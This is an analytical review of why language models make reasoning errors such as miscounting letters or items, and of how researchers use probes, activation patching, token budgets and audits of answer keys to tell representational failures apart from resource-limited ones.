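On the longer strings, giving each letter its own token raised the score by 1.5 points, and reasoning alone lowered it by 4.4. Together they raised it by almost 50. An experimenter who tested only ordinary tokenization would have classed the failure as a persistent error, because extra reasoning did not help. Reasoning did help once each letter had its own token, so much of the failure was resource-limited.

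The model still got 44% of the longer strings wrong when the letters were visible and it wrote out its reasoning, so hidden letters are not the whole problem. Its wrong counts were mostly one to three letters too low, whereas on ordinary strings it often found no a's. Accuracy also depended on the letter. In the same format and length range, the model counted b's correctly 70.8% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a's. Tokenization can't explain this gap, because every letter was its own token. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a letter's frequency in English matters, but the gap between rare z and common e was only about 4 points.

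The experiment probably overstates the effect of tokenization on real words. "Berry" appears often in training data, so a model can learn its spelling, but a chunk like "abaa" rarely appears. Zhang and colleagues also argue that no model can count in a single pass because counting needs more sequential steps as the input grows. That claim is too strong, because TC0 circuits can count in parallel.

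### Which words cause errors

Uzan and Pinter compared words with each other without changing the text. Their benchmark, CharBench, has 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and four tasks. Seven models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, averaged 77.3% on counting a given letter and 48.0% on counting the different letters in a word. They averaged 43.6% on finding the first occurrence of a letter and 32.4% on finding the last. Finding a letter was harder than counting it, as one would expect if models encode which letters a token contains better than the order of those letters.

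Uzan and Pinter correlated whether the model answered each question correctly with properties of the word. The table gives the correlations for counting a given letter, averaged over the seven models.

| Property | Correlation with a right answer |
|---|---|
| True count of the letter | −0.31 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 |
| Average letters per token | −0.14 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 |

In CharBench, the true count predicts errors better than either measure of tokenization. This doesn't contradict the results from separated letters, because the benchmark presents every word as ordinary tokens. Tokenization hides most of a word's letters whether the word is one token or three, so comparing such words can't show how well the model would do if the letters were visible.

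The correlation with the true count is also weaker evidence of poor counting than it seems. A model that always answered 1 without counting would be right when the letter occurs once and wrong when it occurs more often. Mistral-7B may have done something like this, since it had the strongest correlation with the true count, −0.53, and scored 71.7% on counting a letter but no more than 31% on any other task. A default answer is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o, whose correlation was −0.34 even though it scored 89.5%.

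Tokenization mattered more for finding letters. GPT-4o located a letter correctly less often when the token containing it was longer (correlations of −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last). Uzan and Pinter call this token length the most correlated property for such tasks, which is true for GPT-4o. Averaged over all the models, however, the position of the first occurrence had a stronger correlation than the length of its token (−0.31 against −0.23).

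### Letter counts inside small models

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters encode the correct letter count without outputting it. Each prompt for the base models stopped just before the answer, as in "The number of p's in apple is", so the model had to produce it in one forward pass. The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the models scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma almost always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers evenly.

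Datta and colleagues trained linear probes, like those Ait Hou and colleagues used to recover list lengths, and tested them on unfamiliar words. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes recovered how many times a letter occurs in a single token with over 90% accuracy in the early layers. Accuracy was still above 80% at the last token of the word, where the network has to combine the counts from several tokens, but fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the network produces its answer. The probes could recover the right count even when the model's answer was wrong.

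This is evidence against the explanation that the model has not learned the spelling, and it suggests that asking a model to spell may underestimate what it knows. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) studied models of about 7 billion parameters because smaller ones, such as those with 3 billion, spelled tokens too inaccurately to be useful. The smaller models may have learned the spellings but be unable to write them out.

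Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens, which converts the activity at an intermediate layer into answer probabilities, as if the network stopped there. In the late layers, probability moved from the right answer to the wrong one the model gave. The table shows the average shift each component caused, in percentage points.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, second-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
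| Attention, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward block, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Datta and colleagues conclude that these late components suppress the right answer. But they measured the shift only on questions the model got wrong, which for Qwen are mostly those where the count is 2 or 3 and the model answers 1. A component that always favours 1 would appear to suppress the right answer on those questions, but it would help when the answer is 1. The results are therefore equally consistent with active suppression and with a fixed bias towards 1. Such a bias makes sense for a model trained on ordinary text, where a letter that occurs in a word usually occurs once.

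Activation patching, which replaces part of the network's activity with activity from another prompt, did not reveal a clear route from the letters to the answer. Patching individual attention layers restored less than 5% of the preference for the right count. One late attention head in Qwen made the answers worse.

Datta and colleagues found the same patterns in the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models and in versions trained to follow instructions, which scored around 40%. They argue that scale does not solve the problem, but they did not test larger models. They also have not tried fine-tuning. If brief fine-tuning on some words let a 3-billion-parameter model answer correctly on new ones, that would be good evidence it already had most of the information and lacked only the last step.

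### Counting without spelling

Leading models now answer the original strawberry question correctly, though they may have learned that particular answer. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents signs that developers trained recent models on the question. It also includes screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini miscount letters in variants of the question. Gemini failed when the prompt added an extra r to "strawberry" and a confusing remark in brackets. The screenshots were selected from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they show that the errors happen but not how often.

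In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan tested counting without spelling. They asked 126 variants of current models, some with reasoning on and some with it off, to count the items in sequences such as "a, a, a, a" without using tools. Each test began with about 32 items and moved to longer sequences until the model failed. Accuracy collapsed abruptly in every model, and beyond that point the answers often jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Reasoning variants used several times as many tokens for little or no gain.

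This version of the test accepted approximate answers. A model passed at a given length if its average error was below 5% of that length, so a model that always undercounted by two would pass at a length of about 100 items. A revised and larger study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), defines *counting capacity* as the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. Among 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89.

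The abrupt collapse in accuracy is evidence against simple compounding of errors. If the model had the same small chance of error on every item, accuracy would be pᵐ, where p is the chance of handling one item correctly and m is the number of items. It would then fall from 80% to 20% only as the sequence became about seven times longer. In Dai and Fan's tests, accuracy typically fell that far as the sequence grew by one-tenth of the model's capacity, such as from 50 to 55 items.

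Dai and Fan also compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Sixteen models used up their token limit. Raising the limit fourfold increased their capacity by a median of about a dozen items, but some still ran out of tokens. The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. Among the open models studied in detail, reasoning raised capacity by 64% in one and 113% in another, and lowered it by 40% in a third, which kept recounting in groups until it reached its token limit.

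### Could the models number the items?

A person could count 600 a's by writing a number next to each one. The prompts asked for a single number, but a reasoning model can write anything before answering. Numbering works well for a spelled word because each letter in "s1, t2, r3" shows the model its place in the word. When all the items are the same, a note like "a57" does not show which a in the prompt it refers to. The model has to match its notes to the prompt and stop at the right item.

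Tests on images show how this can go wrong. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) had models tag each object in an image as they counted. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, gave a total that matched its number of tags 95% of the time. But for every 100 objects, it missed about 47 and put about 45 tags where there was no object.

Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the text sequence without counting it. Both copied exactly up to a few hundred items and then began to make mistakes, so numbering the items can't extend a model's count indefinitely, because the model would eventually lose its place. However, both models could copy longer sequences than they could count, so a numbered copy might have raised their capacity somewhat. Dai and Fan report that no prompt they tried did better than the plain question. If a model can make an accurate numbered copy but doesn't make one when it needs the total, it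 is using its computation badly, and in that sense the error is a genuine reasoning error.

Reasoning helped much more on a task where the notes are easy to match to the prompt. Dai and Fan had models follow four objects through a series of swaps, much like the balls in the five cups. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could follow longer series, and the median increase across the 13 was 4.6-fold. In the same comparison, counting capacity rose by only 7%.

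### Do models run out of states?

In the May paper, Dai and Fan compared the models' method to counting on fingers. They argued that a model has a limited number of internal states that stand for counts and starts guessing once it has used them all. Their main evidence came from Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that made its first error at 27 items. One direction in its internal activity tracked the count closely up to that point but not beyond it.

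Dai and Fan used activation patching to locate the count within Gemma. They gave the model ten items and copied in activity from prompts with 1 to 26 items. Replacing the activity at the items changed the answer most around layer 31 of 62, while replacing it at the final position changed the answer only around layer 51. The model apparently builds up the count across the items, then moves it to the final position in later layers to produce the answer. Since Gemma counts correctly in the range these prompts covered, the experiment explains its correct counts better than its errors.

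Dai and Fan also tried to correct wrong answers by setting the count direction at the final position to the value it should have had, but this did not reliably work. In the revised study, they made the same kind of edit in six open models on sequences short enough for the models to count, and it almost never changed the answer there either. The failure to correct wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that the model had lost the count or run out of states.

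Other results in the revised study fit the finger comparison poorly. Early layers still carried a weaker signal of the count past the point of collapse, at least in five of the six models. The limit also depended on the symbols. One leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs, which a single fixed supply of states can't explain. The May paper reported that reasoning and coding tasks competed with counting for the same resource. In repeated tests on two newer models, only one kind of second task in each model lowered the count more than the average control did. For one of these models, the difference from a control of equal length could have been due to chance.

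Any network with finite precision has a finite number of states, but this doesn't explain why a model starts failing at 50 items rather than 5,000. The models may have had less practice with long sequences, which could also produce a sharp limit. The revised study replaces its comparison to fingers with the hypothesis that counting measures a more general ability to keep track of something that no single part of the text records.

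The errors of Gemini 3.7 Flash are the clearest evidence against exhausted states. Beyond its limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit stayed right throughout the range tested. Asking for the answer in words or as separate digits did not remove these errors, so they did not come from writing the final number. A model that had run out of states and was guessing would not keep getting the last digit right. Gemini more likely kept counting and lost 100 along the way, perhaps in its reasoning text.

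## What the model represents and what it uses

When Gemini 3.7 Flash gives a count that is exactly 100 too low, it has evidently kept most of the right information. Other errors may come from information that a model never learned. People often blame both kinds of error on a "defective representation", a phrase with at least four meanings. The table illustrates these meanings with a model that gives directions in a city.

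| Defect | In the model that gives directions | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is absent | It knows which turns often follow one another but not where the streets are | No method recovers the map from its internal activity, and brief training does not bring it out |
| The information is present but not used | It encodes the right location but turns as if it were elsewhere | The right location is in its activity when it goes wrong, and strengthening that signal corrects the turn |
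| Separate pieces disagree | It has one map for trips north and another for trips south | Correcting one map leaves the errors on the other kind of trip |
| The organisation fails on new cases | It has memorised whole routes instead of streets | It fails on new routes made up of familiar streets |

Failing to use information the model represents can be a resource-limited error. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes tests in which Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University asked models questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The models readily identified the singer, Stevie Wonder, partway through the layers, but their final answer was wrong when that result reached later layers too slowly. A model that writes "Stevie Wonder" before it answers has the name available from the first layer of the next pass.

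A failure on unfamiliar cases is also hard to interpret from scores alone. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29. Its method of counting may work badly for some numbers, or it may have counted 29 letters and then written 30 because 30 is more common in text. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell these explanations apart.

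### Probes, patches and brief training

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs a model on many prompts and records its activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h. The researcher labels each record with the fact of interest, such as a taxi's location, and fits weights w and a constant b for each possible label k:

score(k) = wₖ · h + bₖ

The probe guesses the label with the highest score, and its accuracy on new prompts shows how much information h contains about the label in this simple form. If the probe fails, h may still contain the information in a more complicated form.

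A probe may succeed because it has learned to do the task itself. Charles Jin of MIT checked for this in a model trained on programs that steer a simulated robot. According to Communications of the ACM, he changed the meanings of the commands to see whether the probe would adapt. It did not, which suggests that it had been reading the robot's position from the model's activity. But even information that the model represents may have no effect on its answer. Suppose h consists of two numbers and the later layers use only the first. A probe could read the second number perfectly, even though changing that number would not affect the answer.

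Activation patching tests whether specific activity inside a model affects its output. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher records the activity at one layer and position for the French prompt, then runs the Italian prompt and substitutes the recorded activity at the same place. If the model now answers "Paris", that activity was enough to change the answer. The recording may contain information besides the country, so a more precise edit changes only the part that a probe or similar method has identified. When a patch has no effect, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

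Light fine-tuning tests how much a model still has to learn. A researcher trains the model briefly, perhaps on 50 examples, and tests it on new ones. If accuracy jumps, the model probably had most of the ability already, since 50 examples can teach it to use information it contains but can't supply thousands of missing facts. Some tasks are easy enough to learn from 50 examples, so the researcher should give the same training to a model without the relevant knowledge.

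### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the transformers learned to predict the next direction without being given a map. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

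All three chose a legal next turn nearly every time, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four played on a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues' stricter test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model that tracks its location should allow the same ones after each. The *compression score* measures how well it does this. They also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones to simulate detours. All the figures are percentages.

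| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 69 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 92 | 5 | 52 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 74 |

At least 96% of each network's routes were valid when there were no detours. But the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the random-walk network's routes contained impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that all three networks had incoherent maps.

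In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection v, they averaged the network's activity over the times the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction uᵥ. Using these directions, they could identify the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

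To test whether the network used them, they edited its activity when the taxi was at intersection X so that it would encode a different intersection, T:

h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

Both intersections were one move from the destination, but in different directions. After the edit, the network chose the correct move from T in 93% of 200 cases. It did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections, and never without an edit. The location signal therefore affects the route.

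The evidence that the network represents how the streets connect is good but less complete. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction and then gave the network a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most on 76.6% of streets.

The network makes illegal moves mainly because it no longer represents its location on the map clearly. It encodes more than 4,500 intersections in 1,600 activation values, so their signals overlap. When a trip is already long but still far from its destination, which was very rare in training, the signal for the true location weakens and noise from other intersections grows. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the true location still had the strongest signal, so a probe could have identified it even though the network chose an illegal move. Removing the noise in those cases cut the probability of an illegal move by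 90%.

Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct location signal after every move. The share of ordinary trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On trips with frequent detours chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Poor use of a good map therefore explains most of the illegal trips in the first test. Most detour failures remained, so this correction does not account for them.

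The reanalysis also changes what the compression score means. The network's activity correctly identified the shared intersection in all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test. In those 94, the network represented both routes as reaching the same place but then had trouble with the long continuations.

The original conclusion holds up better for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and a probe for street connections was right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. The original study's probes were much better at finding the location, but they used fitted weights instead of averages, and their score was averaged over examples, so popular intersections can dominate it. The two networks probably lack most of the map, even though they plan ordinary routes well.

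The networks output only turns, so nobody could test whether more reasoning would help. A larger network did not help. It completed 91.5% of ordinary trips without an illegal move, compared with 96.7% for a network that was also trained on random walks and had the same number of layers but less than a quarter of the width. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding long, distant trips to the training data but have not tried it. If a few such trips fixed the errors, that would be further evidence that the network already had the map.

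Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression score was only 21%, and no model scored above 53% on compression. The study did not vary the amount of reasoning or examine the models' internals. Given the taxi reanalysis, a low compression score is weak evidence that a model represents the seating incoherently.

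### Defining a concept and applying it

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption fails for language models. They call a set of questions S a *keystone* if people can answer all of them correctly only when they understand the concept. If f is the way a person sorts examples and f* is the correct way, then

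f = f* on S implies f = f* everywhere

A model has *potemkin understanding* if it passes a keystone but misapplies the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, write their own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that the lines did not rhyme.

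The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1, which means the models misclassified about 28% of examples. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to read. It also mistakenly halves the rates for writing and editing, which the paper had not doubled.

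The critique is more persuasive on the comparison with people. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. The models' failures are real errors either way, but without human results we can't tell how much they differ from human errors.

To measure incoherence, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In separate requests, they asked each model whether its own text was an example. The incoherence score, which is twice the rate of disagreement, ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In another test, models wrote new questions, produced correct and deliberately wrong answers to them, and graded those answers. The table gives the disagreement rates as percentages, without doubling them.

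| Model | Disagrees with its own examples | Grades its own answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 23 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 1.5 | 33 |

The reasoning models agreed with their own examples much more often but did worse at grading. Their grading may have been worse because a reasoning model can plant subtler mistakes in its deliberately wrong answers, which makes them harder for it to grade. Mancoridis and colleagues did not vary any model's reasoning budget, so it is unclear how much of either difference comes from reasoning.

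"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" interprets the incoherence scores as evidence that models have conflicting representations of the same idea. But GPT-4o's failed rhyme may have a simpler explanation. A model could have one correct concept of an ABAB rhyme scheme, fail to write lines that fit it, and then use the same concept to reject them. Its outputs would conflict because it made a mistake in writing the lines. Game theory examples could go wrong in the same way, since the model has to invent a table of payoffs with exactly the right properties. To show that a model has two conflicting concepts, a researcher would have to find both in its internal activity and show that each controls the model's output on a different task.

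### Stating a rule and following it

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes a similar gap in arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 could explain how to compare decimals and correctly compared 9.90 and 9.11 as a teaching example. When asked directly, it answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, reasoning that "90 is greater than 11", and gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. Its comparison of 90 with 11 was correct but implied that 9.9 is larger, so the model did not use information it had written itself.

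Zhang attributes such errors to separate pathways for explaining a procedure and carrying it out. The main evidence comes from LLaMA2-7B-chat, an old, small model. Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, an equation and a sentence about a real situation. The model's activity for the instructions clustered far from its activity for the other two forms.

This result doesn't establish separate pathways, because instructions and equations contain different words and symbols and would probably produce different activity even if the model used the same knowledge of multiplication for both. Patching could test whether the two forms share machinery. If activity from an instruction about multiplying made the model multiply two numbers it would otherwise have added, the two forms would share at least some of it.

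Zhang also argues that the transformer's design makes exact multiplication impossible in one pass, partly because the feed-forward blocks compute piecewise linear functions, which can't match x × y exactly for all real numbers. But a model only has to produce the right digits for numbers of limited length. Multiplication is also in TC0, so the known limit on a single pass does not rule it out.

Zhang's analysis deliberately excludes models that use tools or explicit reasoning. Zhang accepts that written steps help but regards them as a workaround for the defect. But if an error reliably disappears when the model writes out the steps, the model can follow the rule it states, and the error in its direct answer was resource-limited.

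### Facts stored in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned "A is B" usually can't answer a question that starts from B. They fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models answered almost all questions correctly when the order matched the training text, but only 7% when it was reversed. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

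When the question was reversed, the fine-tuned models assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. If the fact had been available but slightly too weak to determine the answer, the right name should have been at least a little more likely. Berglund and colleagues also noted that models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt. The models could therefore make the inference, but training had stored the fact in a form that worked only in the direction in which it was trained.

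Different training text can largely prevent this. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text together with reversed copies of it that kept names intact, and the models became much better at reversed questions. The architecture stayed the same, so it was not the main obstacle.

The original experiments did not vary how much reasoning the model could do before answering. Reasoning might help with celebrities, because a model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it reached Tom Cruise. It would help less with an invented composer, whose name the model would be unlikely to list.

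In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed that networks can have a broader defect, which they call a *fractured entangled representation*. In such a network, one idea is split into disconnected pieces, and unrelated ideas are mixed together. Their main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, by turning the coordinates of each pixel into a colour. People had bred some of these networks on a website called Picbreeder by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues compared them with networks trained in the standard way to draw the same pictures.

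The two kinds of network drew nearly identical pictures but were organised differently inside. Changing a single connection in the bred skull network could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may have the same defect as the trained network and may generalise worse because of it. The picture networks cannot establish this, because they do not write text, so there was no reasoning to vary, and both kinds drew their picture correctly. Researchers would have to find two separate encodings of one idea in a language model, and show that editing one leaves the errors caused by the other unchanged.

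## Reading the tests together

Few studies look inside a model that closely. More often, researchers give a model more computation, find that an error remains, and conclude that the model represents the problem badly. They tacitly assume that a model with a sound representation would have used the extra computation to reach the right answer.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) similarly classes failures that appear across many tasks as "fundamental" and usually intrinsic to the architecture. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) warns that a model's failure on a task does not show that its architecture can't do the task.

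### Other causes of a persistent error

The budget may still be too small. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested two small Qwen3.5 models on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME. The models were right on 10.5% and 16.2% of attempts with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and on 75.4% and 84.5% with about 65,000. At the lower limit, 84% to 90% of responses ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Turning reasoning on at that limit cut the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 91.7% to 40.0%, so anyone who tested only that limit would have concluded that reasoning hurts performance.

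If accuracy stays flat well past the length of a complete solution, and almost no response reaches the limit, a shortage of tokens is unlikely to be the cause of the errors, though no finite test can rule out an improvement at some larger budget. It helps to count missing answers separately from wrong ones, as Yang and Hou (2026) do in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*. In their tests, 5 of 300 responses by DeepSeek models to mathematics problems hit a limit of 2,048 tokens without giving an answer. With 8,192 tokens, all five had answers, three right and two wrong.

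A model may also have enough tokens and waste them. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 97% of the models it tested used more computation on wrong responses than on right ones, often by looping. Hard questions would produce some of that difference anyway. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used token-level uncertainty to distinguish failures where the model settles on a wrong path early from those where it stays uncertain throughout. A larger token budget seems less likely to help a model that has already settled on a wrong path.

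Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measure progress more directly. They cut a response off partway through, have the model finish it 128 times, and measure the share of completions that reach the right answer. If this share stays flat over thousands of tokens, those tokens did not get the model past anything difficult, though they may still contain routine work that it needed. If the share falls, the model has moved away from a correct solution. An experimenter can rule out wasted computation by showing that the model wrote correct, relevant results throughout its longer response and that altering them changes the answer.

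Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning. As little as 20% of that reasoning let a weaker model solve problems it had not solved before. If the opening did not give away the answer, the weaker model could represent the problem well enough to finish it but lacked an early step.

A researcher can rule out an architectural limit by training a network of the same design and size on the task. If it succeeds with the same budget, the design was not the obstacle. He and colleagues trained small networks that did this on the five-object task, which much larger Qwen3 models failed. If the new network fails too, the test is inconclusive, because a solution may exist that training did not find.

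To test for a learned prior, the experimenter replaces familiar content with invented content and keeps the steps the same. If the error is just as common afterwards, the prior did not cause it. *RAudit* (2026) describes 51 questions about cause and effect on which every model failed under every intervention, writing well-formed arguments for the same biased conclusions. The paper attributes this to biased reasoning that written steps cannot correct. A prior shared by the models would explain the failures, but so would a wrong answer key, and only an expert's check of the 51 answers could distinguish the two.

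Answer keys are wrong often enough to matter. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six sets of physics questions. For four of the sets, they examined the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. Such failures look like the clearest cases of persistent error.

| Source of the apparent error | Questions |
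|---|---|
| Flawed question or answer key | 143 |
| Automatic grader rejected a right answer | 95 |
| The model was wrong | 12 |

In one case the grader rejected the model's answer for the tension in a rope, P/(3√6), because the key had the same value written as √6P/18. The physicists saw the model's responses as they worked, which may have swayed some judgments, but 12 in 250 leaves a lot of room for error. To rule out a flaw in the question, several experts should solve it without seeing the model's answer. They should agree on what it asks and reach the answer in the key.

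Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, suggest an easier first check. If the answer key is wrong, good models should often disagree with it, and if the question is unclear, they should disagree with one another. After cleaning 15 older benchmarks this way, they could attribute more than half of the failures on most of them to bad questions or keys, but some real failures remained. For example, when a question said that a person stirred coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", most of the models they tested, which date from January 2025 or earlier, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

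The physics audit also found genuine reasoning errors that recur. In all four attempts at a question about an exploding projectile, GPT-5.6-Sol applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed. The rule holds only for positions at the same instant, and the fragments can land at different times, so the model used the rule where it does not apply. This is not evidence that the model represents the centre of mass wrongly, because it may have the right concept and fail to check the rule's conditions.

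### When computation does fix the error

When more computation removes an error, the reasoning behind the new answer may be no better. Bachmann and colleagues found correct answers to AIME problems where the chance of success stayed near zero until the very end of the response and then jumped. They link these jumps almost entirely to guessing. The jumps occurred in 20% of the correct responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B and in none of those from Qwen3-32B.

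Taking more samples gives a model more chances to guess the right answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions that ended in the right answer. Some of these solutions had flawed reasoning however many samples the models drew, and the flawed ones were more common on harder problems. None of the models was trained to write long chains of reasoning, so the rates may be lower in current models.

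Checking reasoning by hand is slow, and automatic checks are unreliable. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed counting an attempt only if its answer is right and another model approves its reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues tested three such judges on 720 correct solutions. The judges approved 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% after the researchers changed a number in the middle of each solution. When the researchers changed only the final answer, approval fell to 18%, 34% and 71%. Some of the altered numbers may not have mattered to later steps, but approval by these judges is still weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

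Results are better where software can check every step. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) examined a model trained on logic problems and rewarded only for its final answers. In its 1,768 correct responses, 94.6% of the steps were logically valid. Responses had about 50 steps each, with an average of 2.7 invalid ones, but in 89.4% of the responses the earlier steps entailed the answer. On tasks that require reasoning from a supplied text, *GRACE* (2026) reports that 49.5% of responses with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the right answer. In some of these responses the model corrected itself, and in others it relied on a remembered fact.

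An outside checker can also do work that we then credit to the model. Suppose a model is right with probability q on each attempt, and a program keeps sampling until a checker accepts an answer. The checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. The accepted answer is then right with probability

q / (q + (1 − q)f)

If q = 0.1, a perfect checker (f = 0) raises the system's accuracy to 100%, and a checker that passes 5% of wrong answers raises it to 69%. The model reasons equally well in both cases. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, which is why Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that no amount of resampling can overcome an imperfect checker. An experimenter studying the model should also report its accuracy on single attempts without the checker.

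### Naming the model, the resource and the budget

One could object that every error is resource-limited if we allow enough of the resource, and for sampling this is nearly true. A model that gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts has a 99.995% chance of giving it at least once in 10,000. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew that many samples per problem and found many mathematics problems whose right answers appeared only rarely. But a random number generator would eventually pass the same test, and someone who already has the answer must pick out the correct sample.

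Allowing a larger model makes the claim just as empty. A larger model may use a different method, so its success is evidence about a different reasoner. If any reasoner's success counts, no error is a genuine reasoning error, because some possible network would answer the question correctly.

We can avoid this by making every verdict relative to a model, a resource and a range of budgets, as we did with the budget B in the formula for splitting a shortfall. For one of the two Qwen3.5 models, raising the token limit from 16,000 to 65,000 removed about 73% of its AIME errors. Those errors were resource-limited in reasoning tokens over that range, and the rest persisted. We can't tell from this result what more samples would do.

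A known solution method gives a basis for choosing the budget. If the method solves the problem in 2,000 tokens and the model has 20,000, the budget is adequate, even though the model might find the answer by chance with 20 million. An error at 20,000 tokens then needs an explanation other than a shortage of tokens.

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. An experimenter retries each of those 40 questions in three ways, always starting from the original set-up: a vote among 15 samples, a token limit four times as high, and a fixed procedure that splits the problem into smaller steps.

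| Remedies that work when tried alone | Errors |
|---|---|
| Voting only | 4 |
| Longer reasoning only | 5 |
| Smaller steps only | 3 |
| Voting and longer reasoning | 6 |
| Voting and smaller steps | 2 |
| Longer reasoning and smaller steps | 7 |
| All three | 5 |
| None | 8 |

If the experimenter had instead tried the remedies one after another and credited each error to the first one that worked, the same 40 errors would have produced very different reports.

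| Order of tests | Credited to voting | Credited to longer reasoning | Credited to smaller steps | Unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
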